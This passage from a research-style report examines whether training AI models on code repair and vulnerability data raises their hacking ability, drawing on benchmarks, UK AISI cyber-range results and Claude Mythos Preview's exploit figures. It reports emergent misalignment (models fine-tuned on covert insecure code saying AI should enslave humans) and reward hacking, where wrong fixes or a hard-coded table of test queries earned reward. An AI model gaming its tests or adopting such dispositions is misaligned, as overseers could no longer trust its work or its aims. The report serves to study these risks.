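That last point is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI can refuse requests to GPT-5.4-mini and suspend accounts, but nobody can do this for an open-weight model running on a private computer. The Gemma models without this training are just as easy to download, though, so the added risk depends on how much the training improved their offensive skill. Nobody has published that figure.

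The data arguably serves both attackers and defenders because repairing a vulnerability and exploiting it share steps, including understanding which input the programmer failed to guard against. When the CyberForge team compares its dataset with others, it lists both patching and producing inputs that trigger the vulnerability as tasks the data supports. Some researchers are open about the overlap, including Zhuo and colleagues, who titled a 2026 paper *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*.

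However, CyberForge's training may transfer only partly to finding unknown flaws. The trajectories record a model writing a patch, apparently with a triggering input already available, so the student practises working back from a known failure. A model looking for an unknown flaw has to produce that input itself. The low yield of CyberForge's own pipeline suggests that this is harder than writing the patch, and the students seem to have had little practice at it.

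The evidence so far shows a defensive gain. An offensive gain is plausible, but its size is unknown. Any offensive gain was unintended in the sense that the training rewarded repair. It is harder to say whether the team foresaw it. Their ethical statement acknowledges a gain in general cybersecurity ability, but they published it with the results, so it doesn't show what they expected beforehand.

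### When insecure code changes a model's disposition

Training on flawed code can also change what a model is inclined to do. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant put security flaws into code without telling the user. They then asked it a small set of questions unrelated to programming, chosen to bring out the effect, and about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because nothing in the training data expressed such views. A version trained on secure code didn't behave this way, and neither did one trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a class.

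Later work produced the effect without flawed code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports to produce it in models as small as half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI team linked it to patterns of internal activity associated with toxic characters, and found that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples could restore normal behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets it as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training.

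Emergent misalignment does not require the model to become more capable. Training on bad medical advice has the same effect as training on insecure code, though it teaches no programming. A gain in skill would raise the model's success rate on security tasks, whereas emergent misalignment appears in its answers to unrelated questions.

CyberForge's students are unlikely to develop emergent misalignment, since they learn to remove flaws from code. The model that the AVIATOR team trained to plant flaws is a more plausible candidate, because its correct output is insecure code. But it is explicitly instructed to plant the flaws, as in the classroom version, so there may be no deception for it to generalise from. The tests measure how reliably it plants flaws, and it could score highly whether or not it was misaligned.

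## Error repair: training models on broken code

In error repair, a model receives a broken program and a description of the problem, and must make the program pass its tests. Researchers use such data to train coding assistants, and most of the bugs are unrelated to security. In reinforcement learning, the test results determine the reward.

Repairing code is more routine than decompiling it or planting vulnerabilities, and less related to security. Its effect on hacking skill is also better tested, because one team has scored repair-trained models on hacking competitions. Those models did worse than a comparison model without repair training.

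### Making bugs in bulk

For *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) took working code from 128 popular Python projects and broke it in several ways. They had a language model insert a mistake into a function, or rewrite the function from its description alone, which often produces mistakes even when the model isn't asked to make any. They also made mechanical edits, such as deleting a loop, and undid past improvements. They kept only the changes that broke an existing test, which left 50,137 tasks. The process cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

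Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted some of these tasks, and the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,016 of the successful attempts. Qwen2.5-Coder's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, rose by 33.4 points to 40.2 per cent.

How a bug arises seems to affect what a student model learns from it. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked an AI agent to add features to working projects and kept the cases where this accidentally broke an existing test. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41 per cent of these bugs, compared with 66 per cent of SWE-smith's. Adding 1,200 trajectories from accidental bugs to an existing training mix raised a student's score from 49.9 to 51.9 per cent, while adding trajectories from deliberately planted bugs left it at 49.9.

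Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, did without a teacher. One model plays two roles, planting bugs and repairing them, and learns from both. As the planter it also weakens the project's tests so that they no longer catch the bug. As the repairer it gets the missing test requirements back as its description of the task. The planter's reward depends on $s$, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

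$$
r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails its validity checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

The reward is meant to favour bugs that are hard but possible to fix. It is 0.55 for a bug that the repairer fixes one time in four, and −0.35 for one that it fixes three times in four. A simpler reward for any valid bug worked almost as well.

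Middling difficulty matters because this kind of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing if all of them fail or all succeed. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-growth* that 50 of 63 groups of four attempts were useless for this reason. They have a stronger model demonstrate repairs that the student never manages, then return to reinforcement learning on tasks where the student sometimes succeeds.

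Other researchers have gone back to real code. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes Scale-SWE, a large collection built from real repositories. In the paper's comparison, student models trained on SWE-smith did slightly worse than those trained on SWE-Gym, a much smaller set of real tasks.

The table gives the main results as percentages, except where it shows only a gain in points. SWE-bench Pro is a harder set of 731 public problems.

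| System | Training material | Model trained | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 5,016 trajectories, from a pool of 50,137 tasks | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | SWE-bench Verified | 6.8 | 40.2 |
| BugPilot | about 9,000 trajectories, including SWE-smith bugs | Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 25.0 | 54.6 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | bugs the model made itself | Code World Model 32B | SWE-bench Verified | | +10.4 |
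| Self-play SWE-RL | the same | the same | SWE-bench Pro | | +7.8 |
| Scale-SWE | tasks from real repositories | Qwen3-30B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 22.0 | 64.0 |
| SWE-growth | bugs grown from 101 real issues | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | SWE-bench Pro | 27.7 | 31.7 |

The rows show that repair data has a large benefit for ordinary uses, which matters for deciding how much risk is worth accepting. They are not a ranking of the datasets, because the starting models, teachers and tools all differ.

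### A wrong loop limit

Suppose a shop's program adds up the week's takings, but its loop stops after six days instead of seven. The owner complains that the totals look low. A model repairing the program would typically go through four steps:

- **Reproduce.** It enters takings of £10 for each day and gets £60 instead of £70.
- **Localise.** The daily figures are correct when they reach the adding-up function, but the total that comes out is wrong, so the fault is in that function.
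- **Explain.** The loop's limit is one too low, so the program never counts the last day.
- **Confirm.** With the limit corrected, the total is £70, and the program's other tests still pass.

A vulnerability researcher also has to trigger a fault, find the code responsible, work out why the fault happens and check the explanation, but often without a complaint like the one from the shop's owner to start from.

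A model can also skip the explanation and still earn the reward if the tests are weak enough, in which case it gets little practice at diagnosis. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports 324 confirmed cases in SWE-smith's data where a wrong fix earned the reward, although AI models judged which fixes were wrong. The same audit found ways to cheat on 23 of 100 sampled tasks from a revised version of SWE-bench Pro. One false solution was a table of the 16 queries that the tests used.

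A student model may learn more of the middle steps by imitating a teacher, provided the teacher writes them down. GPT-5 solved more of Sonwane and colleagues' bugs than Claude Sonnet 4 did, but its trajectories contained very little written reasoning. A student trained on them scored 31.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.9 per cent for a student trained in a similar way on Claude's. A student can therefore learn much more from one repair dataset than from another, even when both contain the same bugs and the same passing tests.

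### Repair models in security competitions

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the direct comparison in *Cyber-Zero*, testing models on 323 challenges from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants solve security puzzles to recover a hidden piece of text. SWE-agent-LM-32B, which Yang and colleagues had trained on SWE-smith, averaged 12.7 per cent, against 23.2 per cent for a Qwen2.5 model of the same size without the repair training. Zhuo and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on 9,464 synthetic security trajectories and tested them again.

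Converting the published percentages into numbers of challenges solved makes the pattern easier to see:

| Model | High-school level (91) | University level (192) | Professional level (40) | All (323) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62 | 9 | 4 | 75 |
| Repair-trained 32B | 31 | 8 | 2 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B after security training | 65 | 19 | 6 | 90 |
| Repair-trained 32B after security training | 65 | 13 | 7 | 85 |

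Zhuo and colleagues' conclusion that debugging skills do not transfer to cybersecurity is stronger than these results support. Of the 34 challenges separating the two models before security training, 31 were at high-school level. Both models failed nearly all the harder challenges, so those provide little evidence about transfer either way.

The low score may also reflect trouble with the test format more than a lack of security skill. A smaller repair-trained model, with 7 billion parameters, solved nothing, and its output showed the researchers that it was failing to follow basic instructions. They suspected that it had overfitted to software engineering, or adapted too closely to its training tasks. After security training it scored 16.7 per cent, almost the same as its comparison model's 16.8 per cent. The larger repair-trained model also caught up completely on the high-school challenges.

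The results after security training are more informative, because by then both models had learned the format. The repair-trained model solved 85 challenges, and the other model solved 90. With one attempt per challenge, a gap of five could easily be chance, but there is no sign that repair training had a large hidden benefit for attacking software.

It is not certain which model SWE-agent-LM was compared with. Yang and colleagues built SWE-agent-LM from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, which is specialised for code, but Zhuo and colleagues label their comparison model Qwen2.5-Instruct, the general version. The Coder label is probably right, because Zhuo and colleagues cite the Coder model's technical report for the comparison model, and a second paper, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), lists identical scores under the Coder name.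 If it is right, the comparison shows the same model before and after repair training. Otherwise, it compares two related models that already differed before any repair training.

In the second paper, training on only 486 successful security trajectories raised Qwen3-32B's average score from 22.0 to 31.9 per cent, which suggests how much targeted data can help. The paper didn't test a repair-trained model, but SWE-agent-LM, which was trained on about ten times as many repair trajectories, showed no gain.

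These results may not hold for repair models trained in other ways. SWE-agent-LM learned by imitating a teacher, and Liang and colleagues found that imitation can fail to improve performance on other kinds of task. When they trained a student on demonstrations from more than 6,500 SWE-smith tasks, its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7 to 30.8 per cent. Its score on TerminalBench, a set of general command-line tasks, fell from 11.0 to 9.8 per cent, which is within the normal variation between runs. Their own method, which adds reinforcement learning, raised the TerminalBench score to 17.2 per cent without training on any of its tasks. A model trained that way might also transfer more of its skill to security challenges, but the published scores cover only software engineering and command-line work.

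### From security data to ordinary coding

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Factory*, ran a cleaner experiment, because every version started from the same model, Qwen3-32B. They turned more than 1,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities into repair tasks and fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions. The original model solved 10 of the 80 tasks in an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. It solved 25 after training on 3,000 trajectories and 23 after training on 4,000. Of the 13 extra tasks that the 4,000-trajectory version solved, only four were about security, and three were debugging tasks.

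Training on general tasks also improved a defensive security skill. Luo and colleagues trained another copy of the model on 4,000 trajectories from general terminal work, and its score on their vulnerability-repair test rose from 5.3 to 21.7 per cent. The same amount of security data raised the score to 35.8 per cent, so general training produced more than half the gain that security training did.

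Much of what carried over seems to have been working habits. The untrained model took about 16 steps per task and submitted its fixes without checking them. The models trained on vulnerability repair took about 58 steps, explored more and ran tests. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes a similar change after training that didn't involve programming. The share of coding attempts that included a formal test rose from 37.5 to 73.3 per cent, and the average patch shrank from 416 added lines to 112.

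A dataset's subject is a poor guide to what a model will learn from it. *SecureVibe* trained a model only on solutions that were both working and secure. The model became better at writing working code, but not reliably better at making it secure.

Training on one task can also fail to help with a closely related one. When Wei and colleagues trained one version of their model only to plant bugs, it got worse at repairing them, even though planting bugs requires the model to explore a project, run its tests and understand what the code does.

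### Doesn't this make all programming hazardous?

If fixing a loop limit counts as practice for hacking, then so does almost any exercise in a programming course. Programming requires reading unfamiliar code and checking guesses, so a developer who removed all the data that teaches these skills could not train a coding model. This is a good objection to any rule that classifies datasets as hazardous or harmless by the steps they involve.

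It has less force against a question of degree, namely how much offensive skill a dataset adds for each unit of ordinary benefit:

$$
h = \frac{\text{change in offensive score}}{\text{change in ordinary score}}.
$$

If the comparison model was SWE-agent-LM's parent, SWE-smith training lowered the offensive score by 10.5 points and raised the ordinary score by 33.4, so $h$ is about −0.3. By this measure, SWE-smith was not hazardous for that model. The 486 security trajectories raised the offensive score by 9.9 points. Their ordinary benefit is unknown, but $h$ would fall to 0.1 only if they had raised a coding benchmark score by 99 points.

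The ratio $h$ is crude because a point on a hacking competition is not equivalent to a point on SWE-bench. It is useful for comparing datasets on the same model and tests, but a fixed safety limit would mean little. It is also unreliable when the ordinary score barely changes. Even when $h$ is small, offensive gains can add up over a large dataset. The Qwen team's pipeline produced about 800,000 repair tasks, far more than SWE-smith, and a slight offensive gain from each batch could become a substantial one.

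The ratio may also change as models improve. SWE-agent-LM could solve few of the harder security challenges with or without further training, so it was a poor test of whether the training improves advanced offensive skill. Anthropic attributes the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a far stronger model, to general improvements in coding and reasoning. If that is right, repair data could have a negligible or even negative $h$ in a small model and a positive $h$ in a large one, so a developer would have to measure $h$ again at each scale.

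## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests: how much warning they gave

SWE-agent-LM was too weak at hacking to show how ordinary coding practice affects the strongest models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested those models on cyberattack tasks since 2023, and its 2026 results include several sudden jumps in offensive skill. If that skill is a side effect of general training, developers would want to know whether earlier scores could have predicted the jumps.

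### Isolated tasks and cyber ranges

AISI's older test is a set of capture-the-flag tasks, similar to the competition challenges that Zhuo and colleagues used. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular helped build the advanced tasks, which include reverse engineering, exploiting memory errors and attacking cryptography. Of these, decompilation training seems most likely to help with reverse engineering.

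Each task tests a skill in isolation, but a real attack may need dozens of steps across many machines. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, described capture-the-flag tasks as too simple and unrealistic for evaluating advanced systems, and said they represent defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where researchers can test attacks safely.

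| Range | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small company network with about 20 machines and a planted 32-step route to a protected database | Active defenders, defensive tools, penalties for setting off alarms |
| Cooling Tower | A seven-step attack on an industrial control system | The same |
| Doing Life | A small company network with basic protections, including antivirus on every machine, and a planted 23-step route | Active defenders, incident response, penalties for alarms, cloud services |
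| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted route | Human or AI defenders, cloud services, real users |

AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) also describes an advanced version of Doing Life, which is harder than the standard one. The model starts outside the network instead of inside it, with no passwords and one deliberately vulnerable website to attack, and the machines have up-to-date patches.

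Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and automatic defences on individual machines. AISI tells the model to gain administrative control of the research section but gives it no hints. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, says the aim is to find out whether models can discover an attack path for themselves.

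### The results for 2026

The table gives AISI's main published results for the year. A full run is one in which the model reached the final objective without human help.

| Published | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Expert tasks | 73% |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 full runs |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Expert tasks | 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview |
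| Spring | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| After the GPT-5.5 report | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| After the GPT-5.5 report | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| 1 December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| 1 December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| 1 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |
| 8 December | Claude Mythos 5 | Doing Life | 2 of 10 |
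| 8 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Doing Life | 3 of 10 |
| 8 December | Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Zero Energy | 0 of 12 each |

The publication dates can be misleading, because Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Kimi also completed the advanced version of Doing Life in one of ten attempts, while Mythos 5's best attempt reached step 21 of 23.

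Small differences in the table mean little. Mythos Preview's two scores on expert tasks are 4.4 points apart, which is more than GPT-5.5's lead over it. That comparison also included GPT-5.4, at 52.4 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7, at 48.6. All four models' scores are consistent with five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If AISI tested them that way, GPT-5.5 led by three successful attempts out of 105. AISI first reported 2 full runs of The Last Ones by GPT-5.5, and 3 in a later post.

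GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed, a difference far too large to be chance. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the loss of GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run to an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Zorz reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

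### The conditions on Zero Energy

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure capabilities that a member of the public might not be able to use. Nobody monitored the network or responded to alarms. AISI also turned off a set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into one of the outer machines, which AISI had not intended. This makes it harder to say how they would have done on the network as designed. The fault doesn't explain the difference between the models, assuming GPT-5.6 Sol faced it too.

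Other limitations could have made the test harder than a real attack. The simulated network lacked the forgotten accounts and ageing machines that real organisations accumulate, which usually help an attacker. AISI also expects that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

Irregular, the security company that helped with AISI's isolated tasks, ran its own tests of the same model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two organisations used different targets, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Zero Energy was designed to be hardened but lacked some protections when the tests took place. Together, the tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra can defeat a good deal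 of security, but neither establishes exactly how much.

### Trend estimates and what followed

AISI's trend estimates use a measure called a time horizon. Researchers estimate how long each isolated task would take a human expert, then find the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer was 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

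$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d},$$

where $H_0$ is the horizon at the start. A shorter doubling time means faster progress.

In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

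Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings, which would take about 23 months at the February rate and 39 months at the November rate. Mythos Preview appeared only a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5, and it completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison may overstate the error in the estimates, because AISI fitted its curve to the best models at each date and Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the curve. But Sonnet 4.5 would have to be far below it to explain a gap this large.

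AISI did not present its curve as a forecast, and it had good reason to be cautious. It had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The February figure was fairly robust to the choice of models, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Such a check can show that the past trend was real without showing that it will continue.

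Other estimates pointed to a similar pace. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* combined five sets of tasks, ranging from commands that take seconds to challenges that take hours, and found a doubling time of about five months at a 50 per cent success rate. This agreement with AISI's estimate did not rule out a sudden change of pace, even though the study was done outside AISI and used different tasks.

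AISI also could not say how much faster the new pace was, because its longest isolated task takes an expert 12 hours and the new models succeeded at nearly everything. AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a horizon. The ranges allowed up to 100 million tokens in the spring, and scores were still rising at that limit. A developer relying on the capped results would have underestimated what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

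AISI was more plainly wrong about how long Zero Energy, a harder range, would last. Experts spent five months building it, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI expected it to hold "for a lot longer". AISI had foreseen the general problem, warning in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

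AISI did better at estimating how quickly open-weight models catch up. In July it put their lag behind the best closed models at four to seven months on offensive tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that the estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the spring's jumps, but they did. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi, released about four and a half months after Mythos, performed similarly, although Moonshot didn't publish the weights until November. The tests included only 10 to 12 attempts per range, so they could have missed a modest difference between the two models.

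Tests of closed models may therefore give several months' warning before anyone can download a model with the same abilities. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

### Whether earlier scores contained a warning

A sudden jump on a range doesn't require a sudden jump in skill. Suppose a model completes each step of an attack with probability $p$, and a single failure ends the run. Its chance of completing $n$ steps is

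$$P = p^n.$$

The Last Ones has 32 steps, so a model that succeeds at 90 per cent of steps would finish about 3 per cent of its runs. At 95 per cent it would finish 19 per cent, and at 99 per cent it would finish 72 per cent. Real attacks leave more room for error, because a model can retry a step or find another way round it. Some steps are also much harder than others. Still, steady improvement on single steps can barely change the share of completed runs for a long time and then raise it sharply.

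Counting completed steps gives earlier warning than counting full runs. No model had finished The Last Ones before Mythos Preview, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was already completing an average of 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. Someone following the averages would have known that models were getting halfway, but not that the next one would sometimes finish.

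Zero Energy has no planted route, so there is no fixed list of steps to count. It was also new, so there was no series of earlier scores to extrapolate. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures provided a baseline, but they did not show how close the model had come to succeeding.

Scores on isolated tasks would not have given much warning either. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94 per cent on network attack challenges and 85 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which left little room for improvement. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on both. The two models were almost level on evading detection, at 51 and 52 per cent. Irregular found larger differences on its long attack scenarios.

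General coding scores are the more interesting candidate, because a developer has them long before anyone runs an attack simulation. AISI used results from METR, a non-profit research organisation, to calculate that the time horizon for software engineering had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. This was close to AISI's own February estimate for cyber tasks, so coding progress would have been a good guide to the pace of cyber progress up to that point.

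A coding score would have been a worse guide to what came next. Including Mythos Preview shortened METR's doubling time only slightly, to four months, but the model far exceeded AISI's cyber trend. If cyber skill followed coding skill, one would expect the model to exceed both trends by a similar amount. This is weak evidence, since one extra model can't move a fitted trend very far, and AISI and METR tested somewhat different sets of models. An attack on a whole network also depends heavily on keeping a plan going for many hours, and a model might improve at that without scoring much better on shorter programming tasks.

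OpenAI gave some warning while Astra was still unfinished, announcing that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber risk on OpenAI's scale. This warning came from testing Astra itself rather than from a prediction based on older models.

### The by-product remark

When AISI published its GPT-5.5 results, it raised the possibility that offensive skill was a by-product of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding, and discussed what would follow if so.

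The Decoder left out the "if" and reported that AISI saw attack skills as increasingly emerging from general improvements instead of explicit training. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* kept the condition in its own commentary, which says that if "those gains are being driven by broader advances", cyber risk may rise even when developers don't optimise their models for attack.

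Leaving out the word presents a hypothesis about training as a finding, but AISI's tests could not have established it. Two developers improving at about the same time is consistent with the by-product explanation, since both were presumably working on autonomy and coding. It is equally consistent with both having added more security data or more reinforcement learning on security tasks.

### What a finished model cannot reveal

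Successive models can differ in size, training data, rewards and how long they can work on a problem. The large difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy therefore does not show whether repair tasks, planted flaws or any other synthetic data contributed.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. Yet the model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges and refused none of the tasks. General coding and agent training may have supplied most of the skill, so that removing the obvious security material made little difference. Or the cut may have worked, and the model would otherwise have scored much higher. Some security material may also have survived the filter. AISI tested the model through Moonshot's online service and had no version trained on the uncut data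 to compare it with.

Testing copies of a model saved during its development, called snapshots or checkpoints, narrows the possibilities. After its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer snapshot. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. The earlier version had become stuck on Cooling Tower's ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial equipment, so the improvement may have had little to do with industrial control.

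AISI concluded that skill can increase noticeably without a new model release. The figures for The Last Ones are weak evidence for this on their own, because two equally good versions, each given ten attempts, would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The completion of Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement was real.

A developer knows what training took place between snapshots, so it can look for the cause of a rise in offensive scores in a way that AISI generally can't. If the scores are flat for most of training and then rise during a stage devoted to repairing code, that stage is a likely cause. If they rise steadily throughout, along with scores in mathematics and general knowledge, a general improvement in ability is a better explanation. The developer also learns of the increase while it can still change the remaining training, whereas a test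 just before release may come too late for that.

Timing alone does not establish the cause, though. In a case like Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, where reinforcement learning depended on earlier pretraining, snapshots would show the score rising during reinforcement learning but not that the earlier data made the rise possible. To test whether the suspected data caused the rise, the developer would have to go back to a snapshot from before it and retrain without that data.

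## Claude Mythos Preview: the dispute over where its hacking skill came from

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as a general-purpose model that was strikingly good at computer security. The company said it had not explicitly trained the model to find flaws and build attacks from them. It considered the skill so dangerous that it gave the model only to selected partners, under a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. If Anthropic's explanation is right, this is the strongest known case of offensive skill resulting from ordinary training. An AI researcher outside the company has argued that direct training on cyberattacks is a more likely cause.

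### Crashes and full control

OSS-Fuzz is a public project that looks for flaws in widely used open-source software by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic regularly runs on about a thousand of the project's programs. A model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model produces from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, where the model has complete control over what the program does next.

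Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model, reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It also took full control of ten fully patched targets.

The number of ordinary crashes slightly more than doubled, while the number of cases of full control rose from zero to ten. Ten in 7,000 is still rare, but it is unlikely to be luck. If the two models had been equally likely to take full control, the chance of all ten cases coming from Mythos Preview would have been about one in a thousand. A test that counted only crashes would have shown the doubling but not the rise in full control, which is the most dangerous part of the improvement.

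Anthropic's other main test used the Firefox browser. According to the *System Card* (2026), Mythos Preview started from 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, with five trials for each group. To succeed, it had to copy a secret, which it could do only by running code that the browser's JavaScript engine would normally forbid. In an earlier version of the experiment, Opus 4.6 built two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview built 181 and gained partial control 29 more times. If those figures come from the 250 trials in the system card, its success rate was 72 per cent.

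Almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two flaws, regardless of which crash the model started from. Anthropic also ran the test with those two flaws removed. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws in the next release. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain an attack after a flaw has been exploited.

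*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later reported results on two benchmarks built mainly by university researchers. ExploitBench is the set of 41 Chrome bugs that Lee and Brumley used. ExploitGym has 898 known vulnerabilities and gives the model two hours for each. The table compares the two Claude models on these benchmarks and on CyberGym, in which a model must reproduce known vulnerabilities from short descriptions.

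| Test | What counts | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, about 7,000 runs | Crash at tier 1 or 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| OSS-Fuzz, about 7,000 runs | Full control | 0 | 10 |
| Firefox 147 | Working exploit | 2 in several hundred | 181 |
| CyberGym, 1,507 tasks | Known flaw reproduced | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitGym, 898 tasks | Unauthorised code run through the intended flaw | 15 | 157 |
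| ExploitBench, 41 tasks | Code of the model's choosing run | 0 | 21 |

Memory of published attacks explains some of Mythos Preview's successes, but probably not many. Carlini and colleagues noticed that the model referred to published walkthroughs in a few tests on old Linux flaws, but it also found and exploited previously unreported flaws. Cheng and colleagues tested it on 12 attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move digital money) that became public only after every tested model's training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on all 12.

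### How large the jump was

Anthropic ran all of these comparisons on its own models, though the ExploitBench researchers checked the ExploitBench runs. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one score per model and fitted a trend to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, so the jump is real but its size is quite uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

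The review found a clear advance in building exploits and a much less certain one in finding vulnerabilities. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of model use to the search, and that much searching with an older model would also have raised the count. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Other AI tools had already scanned curl, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding vulnerabilities is that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, partly because building an exploit is a good way to check that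 a flaw is real.

An exploit takes many steps, so small gains at each step can produce a sudden jump in finished exploits, as with AISI's cyber ranges. That effect can't make the Firefox result small, though. Suppose an exploit takes 20 equally hard steps and any failure ends the attempt. Taking "several hundred" attempts as 300, the success rate per step was

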